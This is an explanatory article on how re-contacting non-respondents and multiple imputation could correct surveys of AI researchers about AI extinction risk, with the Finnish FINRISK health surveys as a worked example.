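# Re-contacting non-respondents to correct surveys of AI researchers and AI company staff

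## What is missing when most AI researchers do not answer a survey

Survey researchers sometimes re-contact non-respondents, the people who were invited but gave no answers, to correct results based only on those who replied. They persuade some of these non-respondents to reply, then use the late replies to estimate how the rest would have answered. They also base the estimate on facts they have about everyone they invited, such as age or place of residence. Statisticians have used this method on health surveys, including two in Finland.

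Surveys of artificial intelligence (AI) researchers leave the same kind of gap. Since 2012, several teams have asked researchers when machines will outperform people and how likely the outcome is to be catastrophic. Some of the answers have become standard figures in arguments about the risk of human extinction. In each of the six main surveys, fewer than a third of the invited researchers took part.

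### Six surveys and their response rates

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire in 2012 and 2013 to four groups: people who had attended a conference on the philosophy of AI, people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities about as broad as a person's), members of the Greek AI association, and 100 of the most cited authors in the field. Later teams worked from lists of authors. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote in 2016 to researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS (then called NIPS) and ICML. That survey was the first in a series by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022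 and 2023 rounds. The 2023 round added four publication venues and offered every participant $50.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) put similar questions to NeurIPS and ICML authors between the first two rounds. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 survey that contacted a much broader group, researchers with AI papers on a preprint server, and did not pay participants.

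| Survey | People invited | Date | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | Two sets of conference attendees, Greek AI association, 100 most cited authors | 2012–13 | 170 | 31% |
| Grace and colleagues, first round | NIPS and ICML authors | May–June 2016 | 352 | 21% |
| Zhang and colleagues | NeurIPS and ICML authors | Sept–Oct 2019, partly repeated March 2020 | 524 | 20% |
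| Grace and colleagues, 2022 round | Random half of NeurIPS and ICML authors | June–Aug 2022 | 738 | 17% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 round | Authors at six venues | Oct 2023 | 2,778 | 15% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | Authors of AI preprints | June–July 2024 | 4,260 | 4% |

A response rate depends on what the researchers count. O'Donovan and colleagues give 7.6%, which matches the 7,595 people who started their questionnaire out of 99,516 invited. Of those, 5,318 finished, and the team analysed 4,260. AI Impacts' *FAQ* uses a lower figure of 4%, based on the 4,260. Grace and colleagues' 15% for 2023 is a share of only the email addresses that worked. They collected about 21,800 names, found addresses for 20,066 of them, and excluded the 1,607 addresses that failed. As a share of all the names, the rate is just under 13%.

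Response rates like these are ordinary for long email lists, but they mean that most people on the list did not answer. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 online surveys that found a median response rate of 26% and predicted a rate of around 10% for lists above 20,000 people. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, which had a response rate of 8%.

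The risk figures that people quote come from the 2023 round. Grace and colleagues asked all participants about the long-run effect of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction, and 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%. Each participant also got one of three questions about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median was 5% for the general question, 5% for one limited to the next hundred years, and 10% for one about people losing control of advanced AI systems. Depending on the question, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance.

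These are the last published results of the series. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 and said in its FAQ that the results were coming soon. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, said the same on 30 July 2025 under AlexChalk's forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025). Researchers in 2026 still use the 2023 survey. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes a November experiment that asked more than 200 AI models the general extinction question word for word, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapts the same question for an audience at Harvard.

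In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers which pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose a slower one. In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI systems. Opinion may well have changed in those three years, but the questions also differed, and different kinds of people may have answered. The two percentages alone are not enough to tell how much each of these explains the difference.

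The same difficulty affects a comparison with O'Donovan and colleagues, who asked people what worries them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk. This result is compatible with the 2023 medians, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation. But it does not confirm them, because O'Donovan and colleagues heard from 4% of a different population.

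### Who is missing, and from what

Re-contacting non-respondents can only correct for missing answers from people in the sampling frame, the list from which a survey draws the people it invites. O'Donovan and colleagues found no ready list of AI researchers, so they built one from 43,325 papers with 165,226 authors and wrote to a random selection. An engineer at an AI company who publishes nothing would not be on a list of authors, so reminders would never reach her.

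Answers from invited researchers go missing in two ways. Unit non-response means that a researcher gives no answers at all. In the 2023 round, this includes 492 people who opened the questionnaire but closed it without answering anything. Item non-response means that a researcher takes part but skips a question. It was common in Zhang and colleagues' survey, where 214 of the 524 respondents did not answer the forecasting questions. After a few more exclusions, 296 remained for the forecasts, about 11% of the people contacted. (A technical error had also removed some questions from part of the sample's questionnaires, so some blanks may not be refusals.) Item non-response was slight in 2023, when on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it, so nearly all the missing answers are from people who answered nothing.

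How much damage a missing answer does depends on why it is missing. Statisticians distinguish three cases.

Answers are *missing completely at random* (MCAR) if whether someone answers is unrelated to their views and background, as when a random server fault deletes a researcher's invitation. AI Impacts creates such gaps on purpose, showing each participant a random subset of the questions to keep the survey short. That is why only 1,321 of the 2,778 respondents in 2023 answered the general extinction question. Because chance decided who saw the question, the missing answers reduce precision but add no bias. Critics have mistaken the smaller number for a sign that many respondents skipped the question.

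*Missing at random* (MAR) is a weaker condition with a misleading name. It allows the chance of answering to vary with background data, meaning facts known about everyone in the frame, such as country or employer. But among people with the same background data, whether they answer must be unrelated to what they would have said. Suppose a researcher in Beijing is less likely to reply than one in Toronto, but within each city optimists and pessimists reply equally often. The raw average then overrepresents Toronto, which an analyst can correct by giving each Beijing answer more weight. Something similar happened in 2023, when people in Asia responded at 84% of the base rate, and respondents with an undergraduate education in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years sooner than the others did.

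Müller and Bostrom's results can be used to estimate roughly how much such a correction matters. Their two groups of conference attendees, from events that one or both of them had organised, replied at rates of 65% and 49%. The most cited authors replied at 29% and the Greek association at 10%. The two groups with the higher response rates also gave higher mean probabilities for an existential catastrophe, at 24% and 18%, compared with 8% and 6% in the other two. Müller and Bostrom published an overall mean of 18%. Weighting each group by the number of people invited, instead of the number who replied, lowers it to about 12%. The new figure is right only if the non-respondents in each group held similar views to the respondents, and in the Greek association only 26 of the 250 people invited replied.

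Answers are *missing not at random* (MNAR) if non-respondents would have answered differently from respondents with the same background data. For example, two researchers might have the same university, seniority and citation count, but one thinks talk of extinction is a distraction and deletes the email, while the other thinks it is urgent and fills in the form. They look identical in the background data, so weighting by that data can't correct for the first researcher's missing answers. At least one refusal looks like this. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take a survey in 2023 and declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". How many others declined for such reasons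 is disputed.

The first round's data cannot show whether the missing answers are missing at random (MAR) or missing not at random (MNAR), because telling the two apart requires the missing answers themselves. Grace and colleagues faced this problem in the 2016 round. They looked up public information on about 400 respondents and about 400 non-respondents, and found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin. They could therefore rule out a large bias from these traits, but acknowledged that they could not rule out a large bias from traits they had not measured. A researcher's opinion of AI risk is one such trait, since it does not appear on a CV.

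### How large the error can be

The size of the error follows from simple arithmetic. Let *r* be the response rate, *A* the average answer among respondents, and *B* the average that the non-respondents would have given. The average for everyone in the frame, *M*, combines the two in proportion to their numbers:

*M* = *rA* + (1 − *r*)*B*

The bias is the respondents' average minus the average for everyone. Substituting for *M* gives

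*A* − *M* = *A* − *rA* − (1 − *r*)*B* = (1 − *r*)(*A* − *B*)

The bias equals the share of people who did not answer multiplied by the gap between respondents and non-respondents. If 15% of people respond and the gap is 10 percentage points, the bias is 0.85 × 10 = 8.5 points.

For example, the general extinction question from 2023 had a median of 5% but a mean of 16.2%, because a minority gave very high numbers. If the 85% of the frame who did not respond would have averaged 6.2%, the mean for the whole frame would be 0.15 × 16.2 + 0.85 × 6.2 = 7.7%, less than half the published figure. If they would have averaged 26.2%, the published mean would be 8.5 points too low. If they would also have averaged 16.2%, the published mean would be unbiased despite the low response rate.

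As that last case shows, a low response rate makes bias possible but does not prove it. The bias is the share of people who did not answer multiplied by the gap between their views and those of the people who did, and the response rate determines only the share. A survey with a 4% response rate and a gap of one point is off by about one point, while a survey with a 31% response rate and a gap of 20 points is off by almost 14. Readers have to assume a gap to dismiss the 2023 results because only 15% answered, or assume hardly any gap to accept them as the view of the field.

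Respondents' views will differ from those of the whole frame only if willingness to answer is related to opinion. On the general extinction question, 47% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance. Even if the true share in the whole frame were 30%, the survey would have produced 47% if about 23.5% of researchers with that view and 11.4% of everyone else had answered, for an overall response rate of 15%. That is about a twofold difference in willingness to answer, and nobody has shown that there was one.

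The identity holds for means and percentages but does not apply directly to medians, and the best-known result is a median. However, a median of at least 5% means that the percentage of people who answered 5% or more is at least half. On the question about long-run effects, which all participants received, 58% of respondents answered 5% or more. For the share in the whole frame to fall below half, the bias would have to exceed 8 points. At a 15% response rate, this requires a gap between respondents and non-respondents of more than 8 ÷ 0.85, or about 9.4 points. The median for the frame would therefore drop below 5% if fewer than about 49% of non-respondents would have answered 5% or more. That gap is modest, and smaller than many people would guess from the size of the survey. Having many respondents reduces random error but does not reduce the gap between respondents and non-respondents.

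Comparing the surveys is of limited help because their response rates are so similar. Grace and colleagues found a median probability of 5% for an extremely bad outcome in 2016, 2022 and 2023, while Zhang and colleagues found 2% in 2019. Response rates in these four surveys ranged only from 15% to 21%, and the answers show no clear relation to them. If the mean answers of respondents and non-respondents always differed by 10 points, the bias would be 8.5 points at the lowest response rate and 7.9 at the highest. Differences in wording or timing would easily hide a change that small.

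Even the direction of the gap between respondents and non-respondents is uncertain. Dietterich's refusal suggests that sceptics of AI risk stay away, which would push the risk figures up. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns instead that surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Self-selected groups can give very different answers from the 2023 respondents. Before the event began, the Harvard audience gave a mean of 50.5% on its version of the extinction question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference partly to self-selection, but also to the audience not being AI researchers, to changes in the question and its answer format, and to the years between the surveys, so the difference is a poor guide to the gap among researchers.

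Raising the response rate does little by itself to reduce the bias. If the gap stayed at 10 points, doubling the rate from 15% to 30% would reduce the bias only from 8.5 points to 7. Replies from people who first declined are more useful as evidence about *B*, the one quantity in the identity that the original survey does not measure.

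## How re-contacting and imputation corrected two Finnish health surveys

A survey team can estimate *B*, the average answer that non-respondents would have given, by going back to some of them. Thompson, Kaputa and Bechtel (2018), in *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs*, credit this idea to a 1946 paper by Hansen and Hurwitz. In that design, the team first mails a cheap questionnaire to everyone in the sample, then sends interviewers to a random selection of the people who did not return it, because interviewing all of them would cost too much.

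Suppose 1,000 people get the questionnaire and 400 return it. The team picks 200 of the other 600 at random and interviews them all. Each interviewed person then counts three times, to represent herself and two people who weren't interviewed. If 30% of the mail respondents smoke and 45% of the interviewed people do, the estimate for everyone is 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 45% = 39%. Because the team picked the 200 at random, they represent the 600 whatever reasons people had for not returning the questionnaire.

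This works only if everyone in the follow-up answers. Mather, Boulet and Brennan (2024), in *Subsampling for non-response follow-up in social surveys*, note that Hansen and Hurwitz assumed complete response in the second phase, which Statistics Canada does not get in its follow-ups today. If only 30 of the 200 people agree to an interview, those 30 have selected themselves, and the team has to make an assumption about the other 170. Thompson and colleagues treat such gaps as missing at random (MAR). The Finnish surveys had the same problem on a larger scale, since about six in seven of the people re-contacted did not reply.

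### The 2012 survey

Finnish researchers ran the FINRISK health surveys every five years from 1972 to 2012. *Statistical modelling of selective non-participation in health examination surveys* (Kopra, 2018) reports that the share of invited people who attended the health examination fell from 88% to 58% over those 40 years. Kopra, Härkänen and colleagues (2017) tried to correct the 2012 survey for the people who did not attend in *Adjusting for selective non-participation with re-contact data in the FINRISK 2012 survey*.

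The survey team invited a random sample of 10,000 people aged 25 to 74 in five regions. Each person received an examination appointment and a questionnaire to fill in at home and bring along. The team sent a text message one or two days before the appointment, and anyone who missed it got a phone call or a postcard about a new time. Of those invited, 5,827 took part.

The other 4,173 people received a re-contact letter two to five months after the original survey, with the same questionnaire and a prepaid envelope. Of these, 597 (14.3%) returned the questionnaire and are the re-contact respondents. The remaining 3,576, the final non-respondents, answered in neither round.

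Unlike the original invitation, the re-contact letter did not require a clinic visit, so it could win over people who did not mind the questions but had no time for an examination. The final non-respondents turned down even this easier request, which is a reason to doubt that they resemble the people who answered the letter.

Re-contact respondents were closer in age and sex to participants than to final non-respondents. The average age was 49.7 among participants, 49.2 among re-contact respondents and 44.9 among final non-respondents. Women made up 53% of the first two groups and 46% of the third. But re-contact respondents were more likely than participants to smoke daily. The rates were 28.5% and 23.2% among men, and 19.7% and 16.5% among women.

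### Three assumptions about the people who never answered

To estimate how many people in the whole population smoke, the researchers had to make an assumption about the 3,576 final non-respondents. Kopra and colleagues compare three such assumptions.

The crudest assumption is that participants represent everyone, which requires the missing answers to be missing completely at random (MCAR). The age gap alone shows that they are not. Researchers who publish results only for participants make this assumption, often without stating it.

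Under the missing-at-random (MAR) assumption, participants represent everyone with the same background data, so a 30-year-old man in Helsinki who stayed away is assumed to be as likely to smoke as one who attended. Adjustments based on this assumption miss any tendency of smokers to avoid health examinations more than non-smokers with the same background data.

Kopra and colleagues prefer to assume that re-contact respondents represent everyone with the same background data who missed the examination. A 30-year-old who never responded is assumed to resemble one who missed the examination but returned the later questionnaire. This allows smoking itself to affect who attends the examination, so the first round's answers can be missing not at random (MNAR). The method still needs a MAR assumption for the re-contact round, meaning that among people who missed the examination, smoking must not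 affect who replies once the analyst has accounted for background data.

A simpler version of this idea, which survey researchers call the *continuum of resistance*, is that people who answer only after more effort resemble those who never answer. Kopra and colleagues also adjust for background data.

### Filling in the missing answers

Multiple imputation fills in each missing answer several times with draws from a statistical model, and the differences between the completed datasets show how uncertain the filled-in answers are. Karvanen, Tolonen and colleagues (2016) developed a version of this method for the FINRISK 2007 survey in *Selection bias was reduced by recontacting non-participants*, and Kopra and colleagues then applied it to the 2012 survey.

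The analysts first build a model that predicts each missing answer from other facts about the person. For daily smoking they use logistic regression, which turns a person's characteristics into a probability. The predictors are sex, age, region, education, marital status, self-reported high blood pressure and high cholesterol, how recently someone measured each of these, and heavy drinking. The model for heavy drinking has smoking as a predictor in turn. (Heavy drinking means more than 24 drinks a week for a man or 16 for a woman.)

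Only sex, age and region are available for everyone, because they come from the population register. Education and the other predictors come from the questionnaire, so they are also missing for final non-respondents. The software fills in the missing values by *chained equations*. It starts with provisional values, predicts one variable from all the others, does the same for the next, and repeats the cycle many times.

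What makes this a re-contact method is that participants and everyone else get separate coefficients. With a single background characteristic *x*, such as age, the model for smoking looks like this:

log-odds of smoking = *a* + *bx* + *p*(*c* + *dx*)

Here *p* is 1 for participants and 0 for everyone else. For a person who missed the examination, the last term is zero, leaving *a* + *bx*. Re-contact respondents are the only people with *p* = 0 whose answers are available, so their answers alone determine *a* and *b*. The MAR method leaves out *c* and *d* and fits one model to all the answers, with participants outnumbering re-contact respondents by almost ten to one.

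Suppose the model gives a man who did not take part a 35% probability of smoking. For each completed dataset, the software randomly draws a yes or no with that probability rather than entering 0.35, so he smokes in some datasets and not in others. It also draws new model coefficients for each dataset, because estimates from a few hundred replies are uncertain. Karvanen and colleagues made 50 completed datasets this way.

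The analyst then calculates the smoking rate in each dataset and combines the results by *Rubin's rules*, named after the statistician Donald Rubin. The combined estimate is the average of the rates. Its variance has two parts. Let *W* be the average variance within a dataset, which reflects ordinary sampling error, and let *D* be the variance between the datasets' estimates. With *k* datasets, the total variance *T*, following the formula in SAS's *The MI Procedure*, is

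*T* = *W* + (1 + 1/*k*)*D*

In an invented example, the percentage of men who smoke is 27, 28, 28.5, 29 and 30 in five imputed datasets. The estimate is the average, 28.5%. The variance between the five percentages is 1.25. If the variance within each dataset is 0.4, the total variance is 0.4 + 1.2 × 1.25 = 1.9, and the standard error is its square root, about 1.4 percentage points. An analyst who filled the gaps only once and treated the imputed values as real answers would report a standard error of about 0.6 points.

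Rubin's rules calculate uncertainty as if the model's assumptions were true, so they don't account for the possibility that people who never responded differ from those who responded after re-contact.

### The adjusted rates

The table gives the 2012 estimates as percentages, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Participants | Re-contact respondents | MAR method | Re-contact method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
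| Men, daily smoking | 23.2 (21.6–24.8) | 28.5 (22.9–34.0) | 24.8 (23.1–26.5) | 28.5 (25.9–31.2) |
| Women, daily smoking | 16.5 (15.2–17.8) | 19.7 (15.4–24.0) | 17.1 (15.6–18.5) | 19.0 (15.8–22.2) |
| Men, heavy drinking | 6.8 (5.9–7.8) | 6.8 (3.7–9.9) | 7.1 (5.7–8.4) | 9.4 (7.2–11.6) |
| Women, heavy drinking | 3.0 (2.4–3.6) | 5.0 (2.6–7.4) | 3.2 (2.4–3.9) | 4.8 (3.4–6.3) |

The re-contact method raises all four rates, and the MAR method barely changes them. For men's smoking, the increase is 5.3 points.

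The re-contact estimate for all men in the first row is odd, though, because it equals the 28.5% smoking rate among male re-contact respondents. "All men" includes the participants, only 23.2% of whom smoke, so the rate among men who missed the examination must be well above 28.5%.

The identity from the previous section shows how far above. About 55% of the invited men took part, judging by the share of women in each group. If *B* is the smoking rate of the men who did not, then

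0.55 × 23.2 + 0.45 × *B* = 28.5

which gives a *B* of about 35%. The re-contact respondents are part of this group, and their rate was only 28.5%, so the imputed rate for the final non-respondents must be about 36%. The method assumes that re-contact respondents represent these men given their background data, yet it produces a much higher rate for them.

Final non-respondents are younger, but their age does not explain this. Applying the re-contact respondents' smoking rate in each male age group to the ages of the final non-respondents gives 28.6%, almost no change. Kopra and colleagues publish those ages only for men and women together. Among male re-contact respondents, the age group with the highest smoking rate was 35 to 44, at 36.3%, so nearly all the final non-respondents would have to be in that group to reach 36%.

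Region may contribute, but Kopra and colleagues do not give smoking rates by region. Education and marital status are unlikely to help, because the software filled them in for final non-respondents from the re-contact respondents' answers, which adds no new information about the people who never answered.

The more likely cause is that the model had too few answers for its many coefficients. The software had to fill in answers for 3,576 people from a group of re-contact respondents one-sixth that size, of whom only about 280 were men. Austin and van Buuren (2022), in *The effect of high prevalence of missing data on estimation*, write that there is little research on how multiple imputation performs when a very high share of the data is missing.

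Uncertainty in the coefficients can by itself raise an imputed rate. A smoking probability of 28.5% corresponds to log-odds of −0.92. If the draws of the coefficients move this value up by 1 in one dataset and down by 1 in another, the probabilities become 52% and 13%, which average about 32%. Equal movements up and down in the log-odds tend to raise the average whenever the starting probability is below 50%.

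A related problem arises when everyone in a small group gives the same answer. If none of the 15 or so widowed re-contact respondents drank heavily, for example, the best-fitting coefficient for widowhood would be infinitely negative. White, Daniel and Royston (2010), in *Avoiding bias due to perfect prediction in multiple imputation*, warn that automated procedures may then give severely biased results. One remedy listed in *Categorical data*, a section of Stef van Buuren's online textbook, is to add artificial records with a small weight. If half of those records are smokers, they also pull a low smoking rate up towards 50%. Kopra and colleagues do not discuss why the smoking rate is so high, so it is unclear from their paper whether either effect contributed.

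The same thing happened with heavy drinking, which Kopra and colleagues do discuss. Male participants and male re-contact respondents both had a rate of 6.8%, but the adjusted rate for all men was 9.4%. This implies a rate of almost 13% among the men who missed the examination. Kopra and colleagues give two reasons for the higher adjusted rate. Smokers had about four times the odds of being heavy drinkers, and heavy drinking was much more common among young re-contact respondents, at 15.9% of men aged 25 to 34. Young people were also the most likely to be missing.

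Their explanation is right about the direction of the change, but age accounts for only a small part of its size. The same age calculation as before gives 8.2% for the final non-respondents. Smoking can account for more, but if the imputed smoking rate is too high, the imputed drinking rate will be too high as well. The 15.9% figure is also uncertain because it comes from roughly 60 men, nine or ten of whom drank heavily. Kopra and colleagues give an interval of 12.5% to 19.4%, but for 60 men the usual formula gives about 7% to 25%.

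If all the men who missed the examination smoked at the same rate as the re-contact respondents, the rate for all men would be 0.55 × 23.2 + 0.45 × 28.5 = 25.6%, which is the estimate Hansen and Hurwitz's arithmetic would give. The re-contact answers alone therefore account for 2.4 points of the 5.3-point correction, and the imputation model adds the other 2.9.

### Checking the method against hospital records

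Finnish researchers can test the assumption with data that most countries lack. Every resident has a personal identification code, and a national register has recorded hospital visits since 1969. Kopra and colleagues linked all 10,000 invited people, including those who never answered, to this register. If two groups differ in smoking, drinking or general health, they will probably differ in hospital visits too.

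In the year before the survey, men had 147 hospital visits per 1,000 among participants, 227 among re-contact respondents and 223 among final non-respondents. The last two rates are close, as the re-contact assumption predicts. The women's rates fit the assumption less well, with 156 visits per 1,000 among participants, 269 among re-contact respondents and 207 among final non-respondents.

Kopra and colleagues then compared the groups with a regression model that accounted for age, sex and region. Participants clearly differed from final non-respondents, which counts against the MAR method. Re-contact respondents did not clearly differ from final non-respondents over one year or five years, but the one-year estimate was too imprecise to show that the two groups were the same. Among people liable to have visits, re-contact respondents could have had anywhere from 28% fewer to 65% more visits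 than final non-respondents. Over the full history since 1969, they had about 10% fewer visits, and the interval just excluded zero.

In a more direct test, the researchers treated the final non-respondents' hospital visits as missing, imputed them, and compared the imputed totals with the real ones. The table shows visits per 1,000 people, with the error in brackets.

| | Actual | MAR method | Re-contact method |
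|---|---|---|---|
| Men, one year | 182 | 151 (−31) | 188 (+6) |
| Women, one year | 180 | 150 (−30) | 222 (+42) |
| Men, five years | 773 | 667 (−106) | 834 (+61) |
| Women, five years | 852 | 767 (−85) | 929 (+77) |
| Men, full history | 4,305 | 3,784 (−521) | 4,050 (−255) |
| Women, full history | 5,445 | 5,168 (−277) | 5,538 (+93) |

The re-contact method's estimate is closer to the actual number in five of the six rows. Its confidence intervals are wide but contain the actual number in all six, while the MAR method's intervals never do. This is good evidence that the participants did not represent the non-participants well.

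The exception is women's visits over one year, where the re-contact method is 42 too high and the MAR method is 30 too low. About half of the re-contact method's error arises because the women who replied to the re-contact letter had been in hospital more often than the women who did not. If all the women who missed the examination had the re-contact respondents' rate of 269, the total would be about 200, which is 20 too high. The imputation model added roughly another 22 by giving the final non-respondents a higher rate than the re-contact respondents had, as it did with men's smoking.

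Hospital visits are also only an indirect test of smoking and drinking. Kopra and colleagues consider hospital visits before a survey less convincing evidence than illnesses and deaths after it, because smoking in 2012 cannot have caused a hospital stay in 2011.

### The 2007 survey

Karvanen and colleagues did have later records. In 2007, 6,255 of the 10,000 people invited took part. Of the 3,745 who did not, 473 replied to a re-contact letter. Daily smoking was 21.8% among participants and 33.4% among re-contact respondents. The re-contact method gave an estimate of 27.1% for the whole population (24.8–29.3%), compared with 23.4% from the missing-at-random (MAR) method. The estimate for heavy drinking rose from 5.2% to 6.8%.

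The researchers used death and hospital registers to follow all 10,000 people until the end of 2012. About 22 per 1,000 participants died, compared with 55 per 1,000 re-contact respondents and 50 per 1,000 final non-respondents. After accounting for age and sex, missing the examination predicted death as strongly as being 12.5 years older. Whether a person had replied to the re-contact letter made almost no difference. However, only 34 re-contact respondents died, so their true odds of death could have been about 40% higher or lower than those of final non-respondents.

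The causes of the hospital visits are closer to what the survey was trying to measure. Visits for alcohol-related causes were 11 per 1,000 among participants and 72 per 1,000 in each of the other two groups, re-contact respondents and final non-respondents. For smoking-related causes, the rates were 6 among participants, 29 among re-contact respondents and 12 among final non-respondents. This could mean that smokers were especially likely to answer the re-contact letter, in which case the adjusted smoking rate is too high. But the rate of 29 comes from 11 visits, which one or two very ill people could have made.

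Karvanen and colleagues also imputed the deaths and hospital visits of final non-respondents and compared them with the real figures. The actual death rate for everyone invited was 33.0 per 1,000. The re-contact method gave 39.8 and the MAR method 23.6, so the re-contact method was somewhat closer. The MAR method was closer for hospital visits, giving 1,027 per 1,000 where the re-contact method gave 1,303 and the actual rate was 1,157. Karvanen and colleagues write that the re-contact method's intervals contain the actual figures. This is true of deaths, but the interval for hospital visits, 1,175 to 1,431, does not contain the actual rate.

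These errors help explain the high smoking rate for men in 2012. The imputation must have assigned final non-respondents a death rate of about 71 per 1,000 to produce the overall rate of 39.8. Their real rate, according to the registers, was 50. Even the re-contact respondents, who were older and were supposed to represent the final non-respondents, had a rate of only 55.

Plain substitution, which gives everyone who missed the examination the re-contact respondents' average, would have done better than the imputation on both measures. It yields 34.5 deaths and about 1,166 hospital visits per 1,000, both close to the true figures. It also does better on the one-year and five-year hospital records from 2012, for women as well as men. It does worse on the records going back to 1969, probably because lifetime visits depend heavily on age, which plain substitution doesn't adjust for.

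The evidence that data from participants alone understate smoking in Finland is therefore strong, but the size of the correction is less certain. The smoking rate for men in 2012 could easily be nearer 25.6% than 28.5%. Kopra's thesis describes a model that uses later illnesses and deaths instead of re-contact answers. For 2007, it raised the smoking rate by only about one percentage point, compared with the five that Karvanen and colleagues had found. Kopra suggests that five years of records are too few, because lung cancer and chronic lung disease take about 20 years of daily smoking to develop.

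The choice of method can reverse the apparent trend. Among participants, heavy drinking fell from 5.2% in 2007 to 4.8% in 2012, while the re-contact estimates rose from 6.8% to 7.1%. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

The two Finnish surveys do not show that re-contact respondents resemble final non-respondents elsewhere, and a study of very old people in the Dutch city of Leiden found that they did not. Few countries can test this, because suitable population registers are rare outside the Nordic countries, Belgium and the Netherlands (Mcminn, Martikainen and colleagues, 2021, *Adjustment for survey non-participation using record linkage and multiple imputation*). Researchers in Scotland cannot look up the records of individual non-participants, so Gray, Gorman and colleagues (2019), in *Correcting for non-participation bias in health surveys*, inferred what those people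 were like by comparing participants with the whole population. No register records AI researchers' beliefs, and the nearest substitute is what they have published or said in public.

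## Why AI researchers answer or decline surveys about AI's future

Some researchers may answer a survey because they worry about AI and want that worry counted, while others may decline because they think talk of human extinction is foolish. Researchers may also react to the organisation that sent the invitation, or have no time for any survey. These reasons bias the survey's risk figures only if they are related to researchers' opinions about AI risk.

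There is no register to check, so people who disagree about how much such reasons matter have relied on general theories of survey participation and on indirect signs in the answers AI Impacts received.

### How a survey's topic affects who answers

In *Leverage-Saliency Theory of Survey Participation*, Groves, Singer and Corning proposed that the same feature of a survey attracts some people and leaves others indifferent. A feature such as the topic, sponsor or payment has *leverage* over a person if it makes her more or less willing to take part. It is *salient* if the invitation draws attention to it. According to the US National Research Council's 2013 review, *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys*, the theory assumes that a person takes part if the features she notices add up to a net benefit.

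For example, suppose two researchers each score 16 minutes of their time as −4 and a $50 payment as +5. One worries about AI risk and scores a survey on the subject as +5, while the other finds the subject ridiculous and scores it as −5. If the invitation offers $50 and doesn't reveal the subject, both total +1 and answer. If it names the subject and offers no money, the worried researcher totals +1 and answers, but the sceptic totals −9 and declines. If the payment were worth +10 to each of them, both would answer even with the subject named.

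A survey team can make participation depend less on opinion by keeping the topic vague or paying people. AI Impacts did both in 2023.

Testing the theory is hard because researchers seldom know whether the people who ignored a survey cared about its topic. *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions*, by Groves, Presser and Dipko, addressed this by sampling five populations with known characteristics related to five survey topics. A list of schoolteachers, for instance, identifies people who probably care about education, whether or not they reply. The experiment varied the topic, the population and the incentive (two conditions) to test whether people cooperate more on topics that interest them, whether money reduces that tendency, and whether the tendency distorts the survey's main results. The National Research Council concludes from this work that when the topic influences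 who takes part, refusals cause errors on questions related to the topic.

People who volunteer answer surveys at higher rates than people who do not, so American surveys overestimate how common volunteering is. The National Research Council reports that the difference persists within demographic groups, so the answers are missing not at random (MNAR) and weighting cannot correct the overestimate. The overestimate has probably grown as response rates have fallen, because volunteers make up a larger share of the people who still answer.

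Other surveys seem to be affected much less. The same review describes how the Pew Research Center compared its usual five-day poll, which had a 25% response rate, with a longer and more rigorous poll that reached 50%. In 77 of 84 comparisons, the results were statistically indistinguishable, and in the other seven they differed by 4 to 8 percentage points. This is some evidence that people who need more persuading often think much like those who answer readily. But half the sample did not answer the more rigorous poll, and their views remain unknown.

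A survey's topic can affect participation before anyone sees a question. Keusch, in *The role of topic interest and topic salience*, cites a finding that interest in the topic named in an email's subject line strongly influences whether recipients open or delete the email. Keusch also cites a German study in which 92% of 2,000 respondents called an interesting topic an important or very important reason to take part. But these respondents had all agreed to answer a survey, and people may not know their own reasons well.

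### When lack of time is a harmless reason

Many people who ignore a survey have no strong feelings about it. The National Research Council compares the reasons interviewers recorded for people not taking part in two American health surveys, from 1978 and 2008. Lack of interest came first in both, and lack of time was also near the top. If AI researchers ignore surveys mainly because they are busy, and busy researchers hold similar views to the rest, a response rate of 15% does little to bias the results.

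Being busy is partly a matter of priorities, however. Eleanor Singer's *Toward a Benefit-Cost Theory of Survey Participation* argues that people take part when they judge that the benefits outweigh the costs. A researcher who thinks AI might kill everyone may find 16 minutes for a survey about it when an equally busy colleague does not. AI Impacts acknowledges that someone who says they are too busy might have made time if they had been more concerned.

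The 2023 data give mixed support to the idea that busy researchers hold the same views as others. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations, who are presumably busy, were 69% as likely to respond as the average invited researcher. Grace and colleagues found that 59% of the highly cited respondents gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, compared with 58% of all respondents. But the share was 48% among respondents with 20 or more years in their field. If researchers with that much experience also respond less often than others, the published 58% is slightly too high.

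### AI Impacts' case that the effect is small

AI Impacts argues that researchers' opinions about risk cannot have affected participation enough to produce the 5% median. It first cites the invitation, which described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. It reasons that most recipients did not know about the risk questions, so those questions could not have affected their decision to take part.

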